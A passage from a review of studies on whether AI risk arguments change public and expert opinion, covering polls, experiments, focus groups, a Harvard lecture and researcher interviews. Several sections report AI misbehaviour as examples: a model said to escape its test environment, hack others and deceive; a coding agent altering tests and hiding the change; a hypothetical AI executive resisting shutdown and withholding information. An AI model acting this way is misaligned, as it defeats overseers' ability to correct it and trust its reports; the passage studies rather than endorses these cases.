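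If this explanation is right, most readers whose p(doom) fell had started above 5%, and most whose p(doom) rose had started below it. Grace and Young released the individual answers, so anyone can test this, although with about 45 readers the result would be rough. A better test would give different people different true figures. The August list gave the experts' range as "0.4% to 5%", while AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, the version it keeps up to date, gives only 5%. A text that quoted prominent researchers with much higher estimates might raise p(doom) among the same people.

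The argument is also meant to do something the poll didn't measure. A reader of the AI Impacts blog pointed out that a figure of 5% supports the view that a catastrophe is possible, not that it is likely. The figure could persuade someone that AI deserves serious attention while lowering their estimate of the risk, and that person would count as unpersuaded in a study that recorded only p(doom).

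### Attached counterarguments

In the first round of the poll, 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they had found the argument fairly compelling. This puzzled Grace and Young until they noticed that each argument had a list of counterarguments underneath. They removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth rounds, and estimates then rose on average.

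The first result is unlikely to be due to chance. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur only about 1% of the time. The comparison between rounds is weaker evidence, because the rounds took place at different times and Grace and Young did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments. It still suggests that readers pay some attention to what a text says, since a few lines of counterargument apparently reversed the overall direction of the changes.

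Some of those lines were strong objections. Under the argument about competent AI agents with bad goals, for example, AI Impacts notes that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, so defenders of the argument need to explain why corporations are not an existential risk. Under the argument from large impacts, it notes that small actions also have large consequences through the butterfly effect, so by the same reasoning perhaps nobody should leave the house. Participants read each of these objections at the end of the argument, with no reply to it.

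One reader of Grace's post called it embarrassing that counterarguments could reverse the effect so easily, and proposed adding a reply to each counterargument. If people respond mainly to whichever side speaks last, the replies should push estimates up again, but if they weigh the reasons, the effect should depend on how good the replies are. Nobody ran that version, so the results of the first round fit both explanations.

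Hearing an argument for a conclusion can also reasonably make someone less confident in that conclusion. A person may start with an estimate of 24% because they assume that experts have a powerful argument for AI risk. If they then read four short premises and three unanswered objections, and take this to be the best argument available, they have learned that the case is weaker than they thought. They might call the argument fairly compelling and still lower their estimate.

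### Text boxes, sliders and buttons

Participants gave their probabilities by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range, and the method greatly affected their answers. People changed their estimates more often with the slider, in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number again without remembering it. Some of the recorded changes may therefore have been accidental. Accidental changes should roughly cancel out in the average, but they increase the share of people who seem to have changed their minds.

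The buttons should have missed some changes that typed numbers would show. One button covered everything from 5% to 25%, so a person could go from 6% to 20% without pressing a different one. Yet people switched buttons about as often as they changed a typed number, which Grace found surprising. Grace converted each range to roughly its geometric mean, which for 5% to 25% is about 11%, so a small change across a boundary could also look large. Someone who went from 24% to 26% would seem to have moved much more than two points. The conversion may also be why the overall median was 11%, an unusual number for so many people to choose on their own.

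The buttons lowered people's starting estimates as well. Young attributes this to two buttons labelled "<1%" and "1-5%", which brought low probabilities to mind and made them seem socially acceptable. This effect looks larger than that of any argument, which is a reason to distrust the absolute numbers. One reader of the post doubted that ordinary people really expect a one-in-nine chance of extinction, since the world would look very different if they did. The phrase "substantially disempowered" may also have covered outcomes that some participants considered fairly mild.

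A 2023 study by Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect of format. According to Grace's *FAQ* (2025) on her surveys of AI researchers, people in the study gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they were asked for an answer of the form "1 in X" and shown examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace knows of no other study that has found this. She also doubts that people who say 5% mean something like 0.0001%, because they could have said 0% or 1%.

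Before-and-after comparisons still have some value, because if two groups use the same format and read different texts, the format cannot explain a difference between them. But a change of one or two points in p(doom) is small compared with the effect that the design of the question can have on answers.

### Four essays on Slate Star Codex

Eight years earlier, in September 2016, the blogger Scott Alexander had tried a similar experiment with much longer texts. *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016) invited readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to take part, especially those who knew nothing about AI risk or thought it was stupid. The last digit of each participant's birth date determined which of five essays they read. Four made the case for AI risk, including a popular article from the website Wait But Why and a draft of Alexander's own. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, argued that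 we may not live in a computer simulation and served as a placebo.

Alexander removed the authors' names, and 67% of participants had no idea who wrote their essay. About 70% finished it. His main question, chosen in advance, was how concerned people were about AI risk overall, on a scale from 1 to 10. According to *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, concern rose by about half a point. Readers of the four AI essays were significantly more concerned afterward than readers of the placebo, but the four essays' effects did not differ significantly from one another.

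The *AI Persuasion Followup Survey* (2016) went out on October 20, about a month after the first. By then average concern had fallen by about 0.2 points, which left roughly two-thirds of the original effect. The effect was more durable than that of the political messages in Coppock's research, which lost at least half of their effect in ten days. But only 2,347 people took the second survey, compared with 3,627 for the first. A participant suggested that the missing people may have found the subject unpleasant. If those who returned were the people who had liked their essay, the effect would look more durable than it was. However, every group lost people, including the placebo group.

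The experiment was large enough to detect modest effects, but it did not test argument quality, because the placebo was on a different subject and so was not a dummy argument. The difference between it and the other essays could come from good reasons, from half an hour spent thinking about AI, or from politeness toward a blogger whom the participants liked. One participant asked whether the result would hold if "someone less beloved" ran the study. Alexander had asked only half of the participants for their views beforehand, and the two halves gave similar results. This makes it less likely that people were adjusting a remembered answer to please him, but those with no earlier answer could still have been polite. He also replied that some readers of the placebo had not realized it was a placebo and complained that they could not see what it had to do with AI.

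The four AI essays had similar results, which suggests that length and style mattered little. Lyle Cantor estimated that his essay was about a fifth as long as the others, and several commenters called it dry, academic or too reliant on famous names. Its immediate effect was not significantly smaller than theirs, although it faded unusually sharply over the month, which Alexander attributed to noise. All four essays were serious attempts to persuade, so the results do not show that bad arguments work as well as good ones.

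He also asked about separate steps in the argument, again on a scale from 1 to 10.

| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| we invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| it becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| it becomes superintelligent within 1 year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

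The essays emphasized different steps, so if people were following the arguments, each essay should have had the most effect on the steps it argued for. Alexander found little evidence of this. He thought people who became more worried in general might have raised all their answers, which would fit a change of attitude better than a response to particular premises. The data were too noisy for him to tell whether this had happened.

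The 60% of participants who said they knew the subject fairly well or better had less to learn from the essays. Those with only "a little familiarity" became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 for the average participant. This difference is in the direction expected on the argument-quality account, but Alexander did not consider it meaningful given the smaller sample. He also found that people who knew more about AI risk were more concerned about it, with a correlation of 0.47. This could be because the arguments persuade people who study them, but Alexander thought that people who were already worried chose to study the subject.

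Readers' comments on the experiment show how an objection to one premise can stop someone from accepting the rest of an argument. One reader wrote that a machine bent on turning the universe into paperclips, a standard thought experiment about misaligned goals, could not count as intelligent at all. The essay had done little to persuade this reader of its assumptions. Another could not see how an AI trained to run a factory would come to steal, hack and manipulate people before anyone noticed. Both readers could identify the step they rejected. The argument-quality account predicts this kind of disagreement, although the comments cannot show whether the objections caused the readers' disbelief or came afterwards.

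### Nobody has repeated either study

Both studies are too old to show much about how worried people are today. Alexander's readers answered six years before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had used an AI system that could hold a conversation. Grace and Young's participants had probably heard of such systems, but they answered in 2024. The same texts may also affect readers differently now, because a reader who now finds very capable AI plausible has one less reason to dismiss the rest of the argument.

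Nobody appears to have repeated either study. In a pilot experiment by Noah Wilson, 79% of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes with educational material on catastrophic risks. The apparent conflict with the AI Impacts poll may be due to method, since Wilson asked people whether their views had changed, while Grace and Young compared two separate estimates. Guess and Coppock's work on the death penalty suggests that Wilson's method can make changes look much larger than they are.

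*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared talk of extinction with talk of nearer harms. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes how focus groups reacted to campaign messages, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. None of these more recent studies compared a sound AI risk argument with a dummy argument that had the same introduction. That comparison would need several hundred readers for each text.

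## News headlines, campaign messages and a public lecture

Most people learn about AI risk from headlines, campaign messages or, occasionally, someone making the case at length. Researchers have tested all three on the public. The headlines contained almost no argument, the campaign messages were short appeals, and the lecture and discussion lasted about an hour. If people respond mainly to argument quality, the lecture should have had by far the largest effect.

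The studies are hard to compare because they measured different responses: belief, concern and mobilization. Belief is how probable a person thinks an AI catastrophe is. Concern is how much the prospect worries them, or how high they rank it among other problems. Mobilization is willingness to act, for example by signing a petition or voting for a different candidate. A message can affect one of these without changing the others.

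### Headlines

Critics of AI risk arguments often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines, about existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ only in content. A control group read no headlines.

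Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, particular outcomes. Headlines about existential risk raised the ratings for that risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February 2024 and by 0.25 points in June. The June participants also used a ten-point scale, on which the ratings rose by 0.31 points. Relative to the length of the scale, this rise was about half as large as those on the five-point scale, and it was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses.

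The question is also vaguer than one about p(doom), because a person can come to think that AI could cause a catastrophe without thinking that it is any more likely to. Hoes and Gilardi worried that their question mixed different things, so in May and June they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The consistent effect they report is still on capability.

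They found no consistent evidence that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction and did not recur in June. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the result for individuals but points out that talk of extinction could still affect what institutions fund and regulate.

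In February, headlines about existential risk also raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. A story about human extinction gives little reason to expect more biased decisions or more misinformation, so some readers may have become warier of AI in general. Alexander suspected the same of his essay readers, who raised their answers to several unrelated questions at once. In the June experiment, the rise was smaller, at 0.12 points, and was not significant after correction.

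A headline offers almost no reasons, so its effect can't come from argument quality in the usual sense, but the headline can still provide evidence. Someone who reads for the first time that scientists fear human extinction learns something about what scientists think, and a small rise in concern is reasonable if the reader trusts them. But the control group read nothing, so part of the effect may come from participants having AI disasters in mind or guessing what the researchers hoped to see. People who had read about immediate harms would make a better comparison, since they too had just read bad news about AI.

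The size of the effect is harder to explain by argument quality. Alexander's long essays raised concern by about half a point on a ten-point scale, or 6% of its length. Five headlines raised perceived capability by 6% of the length of one scale and 3% of the other. The comparison is loose because the questions were different and most of Alexander's readers already knew the subject. Still, if reasons accounted for most of the change in opinion, long essays full of them should have had a much larger effect than a handful of headlines.

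Articles and videos had larger effects in a 2023 study by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks. Its *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch participants, who estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video, and then gave a new estimate. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, compared with 1.07 for the short texts in the AI Impacts poll. But the study had no control group, and participants could easily guess which answer the researchers wanted.

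Videos raised estimates more than articles did, by an average of 4.8 points. The videos showed warnings from Elon Musk and a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warnings, while the articles included a 500-word Vox explanation of the argument. This suggests that a famous speaker may matter more than a summary of the reasons, although people may simply pay more attention to a video.

The climate of opinion may also affect how many people see a warning. Fortune (2026) reported that a post by Jacob Coxon about the dangers of AI passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's nearly identical post, written when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million. Fortune attributes the difference to a change in the political climate, not to the argument. But a steadily more receptive public can't fully explain the difference, because Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026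 reached only about a million views in its first two days. View counts also include people who read a post and dismissed it as ridiculous.

### Campaign messages

The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation, studied which messages would do most to get people to take steps such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

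Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk scored lower. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

These scores measure which messages people would rather act on, and are weak evidence of what they believe. Someone who is sure that AI will cause extinction, but thinks that writing to their representative is pointless, might choose the message about jobs, and so might someone who considers the whole AI risk argument unsound. The method also only compares the messages with one another, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had moved people strongly or none had moved them at all.

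Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average would have been zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst about equally often. A badly written message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in a similar way.

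Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the message scored low because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. If so, people would resist even a sound argument, much as the prior-attitudes account predicts. But they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms in the case of AI, and their message test didn't measure belief. They accept the AI risk argument, so they had no obvious wish to see it fail. But they recommend campaigning on jobs and children and then steering the resulting regulation toward catastrophic risks, a strategy their results support.

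Messages about jobs may succeed because people already care about employment, not because the messages change their minds. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, told randomly chosen groups of Americans that experts expected AI to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those told that the threat was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant date.

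People also respond differently when they don't have to choose between dangers. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, asked American voters when AI companies should face major fines or penalties. About 70% supported them if an AI system persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% if a system went rogue and shut down a power plant. A power failure is far less serious than extinction, and supporting a fine in a survey requires no sacrifice. Even so, many people who would rather campaign about children seem to take a concrete loss of control seriously.

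### Belief without concern, and concern without belief

Many people who say that AI may end humanity do not treat it as an important political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, taken in late May and early June. Of these voters, 27% called it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. Blue Rose Research (2026) found in January that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year.

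Some of these voters may not have meant what they said, since calling extinction likely in a poll has no consequences for them. Others may think the danger is far away or that politicians can't prevent it. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical to people as long as they see no effect on their own lives. Whatever the reason, an experiment could raise p(doom) substantially without changing how anyone votes.

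People can also reject a call for action without rejecting the argument behind it. In 2023 Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans about a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, and asked those who disagreed to explain why. Many said that other threats were more imminent. Only 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, and this was not the most common reason. Treating disagreement with the statement as disbelief in the risk would therefore misinterpret most of these answers.

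In focus groups run by Engagious in July and August 2026, conservative and liberal men and women supported six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. But it was much harder to convince them that catastrophic risks were plausible. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

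For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its restricted test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it. Engagious reports that the story had a sizable persuasive effect, and that talk of future dangers stopped seeming like scaremongering.

The incident apparently persuaded people whom the executives' warnings had not. This is better evidence for the argument-quality account than anything in the headline experiments, because the warnings were elite cues, while the incident directly supports the premises about unintended goals and failing safeguards.

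But Engagious did not run a controlled experiment. The August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one that AI is dehumanizing. Either change could have made participants more receptive. The story may also have worked because it was vivid; participants mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* in response. A fairer test would compare the incident with an equally dramatic story unrelated to whether AI systems can escape control.

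### A lecture at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

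Soares gave evidence for some premises and analogies for others, according to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026). He said that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and that the resulting systems pursue a substitute for the intended goal. His example was a coding agent that changes the tests it is failing instead of fixing the program. When told to stop, the agent apologizes, but sometimes changes the tests again and hides the change better. To explain how such a system could overpower people, he compared it to early humans, who went from the savannah to nuclear weapons.

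Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, asking for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys with answers that could be matched. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The changes varied with how much people said they had heard about the arguments before that day.

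| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This pattern fits the argument-quality account, because newcomers had the most to learn. Starting estimates also did not significantly predict who changed their estimates. If a simple version of the prior-attitudes account were right, people who were already worried would have accepted the case and skeptics would have rejected it.

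However, weak attitudes would produce the same pattern, because a bad argument, a confident speaker or a sympathetic crowd can change them too. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone whose mind had just changed might decide in retrospect that they had known very little, which would make newcomers seem more persuadable than they were. Asking people as they arrived would have avoided this problem.

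The audience was also unusual. Harvard (2026) advertised the talk with the book's subtitle, "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All", and people chose to come. Their average p(doom) before the talk was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. The audience probably included too few skeptics to show how skeptics respond. Most of the audience may also have shared other prior attitudes that led them to come, such as trust in Soares or openness to his conclusion.

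The answer options hid some changes and exaggerated others, much as the buttons in the AI Impacts poll did. Participants chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints. Someone in the middle of a range had to give the event a likelihood ratio of at least 1.5 to reach the next one. The lowest range covered everything under 5%, so the skeptical listener in the earlier example, who went from 1% to 2.9%, would have appeared to ignore the argument.

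Social pressure could have pushed answers up. The surveys were anonymous, but people had just spent an hour with a speaker who thought they were in mortal danger, and they could tell which answer he hoped for. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and also report that average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale and that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident. They take this as a sign that beliefs genuinely changed, but people carried along by a persuasive speaker would probably feel more confident too.

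Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, so he had a stake in the result. That is no reason to doubt the counts, but it would have been better if someone else had designed the survey and interpreted the answers. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing him. Forty people completed only the first survey. If those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the rise would look larger than it was.

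The ten self-described experts are too few to support a firm conclusion. If each had been as likely to raise their estimate as the people who knew "a great deal", there would still have been about an 8% chance that none did. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models learn human values from human writing. This explanation is little more than a guess, because only two experts lowered their estimates.

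In percentage points, the hour-long Harvard lecture had about the same effect as the articles and videos that Existential Risk Observatory tested. In log-odds, its effect was only about half as large, because the Harvard audience started much closer to 50%. The data do not yet show the lecture's advantage over shorter appeals that the argument-quality account predicts. But 82% of the Harvard participants already knew at least a moderate amount about the subject, and newcomers hearing the same lecture might have moved much further, so a long argument could still be more persuasive than a short video.

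### When the other side is on stage

Kestin raised objections at Harvard, but nobody there was trying to win the argument for the other side. In June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, that AI research and development posed an existential threat. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against them. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterward, 64% agreed. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* records this as a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

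A three-point change is too small to show that either side persuaded anyone. The voting system also failed, so organizers collected the final votes by email, and an unknown number of people did not reply. Many people could still have changed their minds, because shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. At most, the result suggests that a large rise like the one among Harvard's newcomers is not guaranteed when capable opponents answer each point.

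Two people who watched the debate disagreed about which side had argued better. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, thought that LeCun and Mitchell had by far the weaker case, but admitted that he was heavily biased. A reader replied that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points. Lord, Ross and Lepper found the same kind of biased rating with the death penalty. Yet the reader also reported moving toward Bengio's position, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell had said only things the reader already knew and agreed with. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it suggests that people who favor one side's arguments can still learn more from the other's.

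## AI researchers given the arguments: 97 interviews and a reading experiment

AI researchers should object to particular premises and change their minds when someone answers the objection if they respond to argument quality, but reach much the same verdict whatever anyone tells them if they respond from prior attitudes. Vael Gates spent most of an hour discussing the arguments about AI risk with each researcher, and Severin Field gave researchers a short passage to read.

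### The interviews

Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers by video in February and early March 2022. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates later looked for patterns in their answers. Gates picked 92 of the researchers from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Thirty-eight were PhD students, and the median age was about 30.

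The invitations offered payment and did not mention AI safety, so people's views on it were unlikely to affect whether they accepted. But Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% responded, and that those who did tended to be friendly, sociable people with time to spare. They may be more willing than their colleagues to consider a stranger's argument, or to agree with it out of politeness.

Gates (2022), in *Risks from Advanced AI June 2022*, describes the interviews as back-and-forth discussions. Gates first asked when, if ever, AI would be able to replace people in every current job, then presented two arguments.

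The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates asked people to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Wishes like these are hard to translate into mathematics that a system can optimize.

The second argument was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited in pursuing their goals, and that this is also dangerous. The AI chief executive notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. If it needs their approval and they want a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever might make them object. This is a case of instrumental convergence, since staying switched on, like power, is useful for almost any goal. A robot that fetches coffee needs no survival instinct to resist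 being switched off. As Stuart Russell put it, in a line Gates quotes, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

| | Unintended goals | Resisting shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| People with a recorded answer | 95 | 91 |
| Called the argument valid at some point | 55 | 55 |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |
| Did both | at least 18 | at least 15 |

About 60% called each argument valid at least once. At most 37 people called the first argument invalid at least once, and at most 40 the second. Some of those who did both may have changed their minds during the conversation. Others may have accepted only part of the statement, agreeing that systems will not do exactly what their designers want but denying that this is dangerous.

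Neither statement mentions extinction, so a person could accept both and still have a low p(doom). The counts are also rough because one person, who knew what the study was about, did most of the coding, and no second coder checked every answer.

### Objections to a premise and reasons to change the subject

Most of the common objections disputed something that the AI risk argument needs.

| Objection | What it disputes |
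|---|---|
| Current progress gives no sign of human-level AI | Whether developers will build very capable AI |
| Designers will not write the objective that way | Whether systems will have unintended goals |
| People have conflicting goals too, or alignment need not be perfect | Whether unintended goals would be dangerous |
| People could physically stop the system | Whether it could overpower them |
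| Developers will test systems, and people or other AI systems will oversee them | Whether safeguards will fail |

In other replies, interviewees set the argument aside without saying what was wrong with it. Seventeen people said misuse of AI was a bigger problem, and 11 said AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Seven said they would need to know what type of AI was coming before thinking about how to make it safe. These can all be sensible reasons to work on something else, but a person could give any of them and still accept every premise of the argument.

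One of the most common objections to the first argument, that developers would solve alignment problems in the normal course of their work, is harder to classify. People who can explain how developers would do this are disputing the premise about safeguards, but those who merely assume that someone else will take care of it have set the argument aside. The coders put both kinds of answer in the same category.

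A few replies addressed a claim Gates had not made. Some researchers wanted to discuss whether AI could be conscious, although a system could resist shutdown without being conscious. Many complained about the public's fear of the Terminator, which suggests they had first heard of AI risk in a form they found ridiculous.

The objections in the table fit the argument-quality account, because researchers who respond to reasons should be able to identify the step they doubt. But Gates had asked them to assess an argument, so even someone who had rejected the conclusion immediately would have had to come up with a reason. The reasons they gave may not be what produced their opinions, and the same is true of the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analyzed.

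Gates also argued back. When researchers said that people have alignment problems too, Gates replied that most people have little power, and that humans resemble one another far more than they would resemble an AI system. When some suggested not telling the system that people could shut it down, Gates answered that it would probably work this out. Some of the 55 people who called each argument valid may have done so only after a reply like this. A good answer may have persuaded them, or they may not have wanted to keep arguing with a pleasant interviewer who was paying them.

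### What the interviews changed

In late July, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Forty-two (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work.

Participants were not asked which beliefs had changed or in which direction. Of those who had called the first argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. For the second argument, the share was higher among those who had called it valid, at 54% compared with about 47%. The 51% who reported a lasting effect overall therefore can't all be people who became more worried. A skeptic who had never thought about the subject might have come away with better reasons for skepticism and answered yes.

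The results for the 12 people who did something new at work are also puzzling. None had said during the interview that they would be interested in alignment research, and almost none had heard of AI alignment before. Perhaps people new to the subject had the most to learn, as Kestin and Soares found with the newcomers at Harvard. But Gates asked only for a yes or no, so we don't know what these people did.

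In the later interviews, Gates also asked whether people had changed their minds during the conversation, and 24 of the 58 with a recorded answer (41%) said they had. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they seemed frustrated. If none of the other 39 had changed their minds, the figure would be 25% of all 97 interviewees. Gates was similarly selective in asking about interest in alignment research. Selective asking is less of a problem for the two main arguments, because nearly everyone responded to them.

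People who said they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later, with a correlation of 0.49. Gates found little else that predicted who would report one. Neither sympathy for the arguments nor the date by which people expected human-level AI made a clear difference. Like the Harvard result, this counts slightly against a simple version of the prior-attitudes account.

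### Expecting human-level AI

About 75% of the researchers said at some point that human-level AI would eventually exist, though many thought it would take more than 50 years. Those who accepted either argument usually expected human-level AI, but the reverse was less often true. Gates concludes that expecting human-level AI is "approximately a prerequisite" for concern about AI risk.

Part of this asymmetry arises because more people expected human-level AI (about 75%) than accepted the first argument (about 58%). Even if the two beliefs were unrelated, about 75% of those who accepted the argument would expect human-level AI, while only about 58% of those who expected it would accept the argument. Better evidence that the beliefs are related is that people who expected human-level AI were more likely than the others to accept each argument. The correlations were modest, at 0.28 for the first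 argument and 0.27 for the second.

The order of the questions may have strengthened it. Gates asked about human-level AI first, and someone who has just said that it will never exist may not think carefully about how it would behave. Such a person could, without contradiction, accept both arguments as claims about what would happen if people built it.

Some people reconsidered this belief during the interview. Of the 30 who said at some point that human-level AI would never happen, nine also estimated when it might. Gates and a colleague checked four of those nine transcripts and found that the estimate came later in the conversation. An hour's discussion can apparently weaken a belief that would otherwise keep someone from taking the rest of the argument seriously.

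### Three warnings and a neutral article

Gates had no comparison group, so there is no way to know how many researchers would have reported a lasting effect after an hour's conversation about something else. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did include one. He surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning, and randomly assigned each to read one of four short passages:

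- an excerpt from an essay by Stuart Russell on the difficulty of giving AI the right goals
- an excerpt from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that concentrates on other technologies
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic scenario set in the near future
- a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, which did not mention human-level AI or extinction

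Before and after reading, people rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field based these on objections he extracted, with the help of a language model, from 42 of Gates's interviews. The statements included "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" and "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. No passage, not even the WIRED article, had a clearly different effect from the others. Readers rated Russell's essay the most plausible and convincing, but it did not detectably change their beliefs.

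Field suggests that people may have been defensive and found it hard to update their beliefs, but his experiment was too small to establish this. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage. If people's ratings before and after were strongly correlated (say, at 0.8), the experiment would usually have missed an effect smaller than about half a point, even with results for the three warnings combined. It would probably have missed an effect as large as that of Scott Alexander's long essays, which is equivalent to about 0.2 points on Field's scale.

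The passages were also poor tests of argument quality. They took less than five minutes to read, and Joy's was mainly about technologies other than AI. Some readers had specific complaints. One objected to extrapolating from a trend on a graph, since by the same logic Moore's law would eventually produce transistors smaller than the shortest meaningful length in physics. Another said that a passage contained no evidence, only dramatic storytelling. A person who rejects a passage for reasons like these may be responding to the quality of its argument.

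An earlier pilot, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, suggests that researchers want a different kind of text from the Russell essay that Field's participants liked best. About 28 published machine-learning researchers rated eight introductions to AI safety. They preferred technical pieces, usually by machine-learning researchers, and disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on extinction. Russell's essay came fifth, and a talk by Joseph Carlsmith on his version of the AI risk argument came last.

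The researchers may have preferred some pieces for their quality, because a technical piece can offer evidence that a philosophical one lacks. But a reader of the pilot pointed out that the best-liked pieces were also less direct about extinction. The researchers may therefore have disliked Carlsmith's talk because of its conclusion. The pilot did not measure whether any of the pieces changed the researchers' views on extinction. Separating these explanations would require giving researchers a technical argument for an alarming conclusion and a philosophical one for a reassuring conclusion.

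About 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and he acknowledges that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. That would affect his figures on what experts believe more than his comparison between passages, because he assigned the passages at random after people had agreed to take part. But if most participants had already thought about the subject, they would have had less to learn from any of the passages.

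### Tool or agent?

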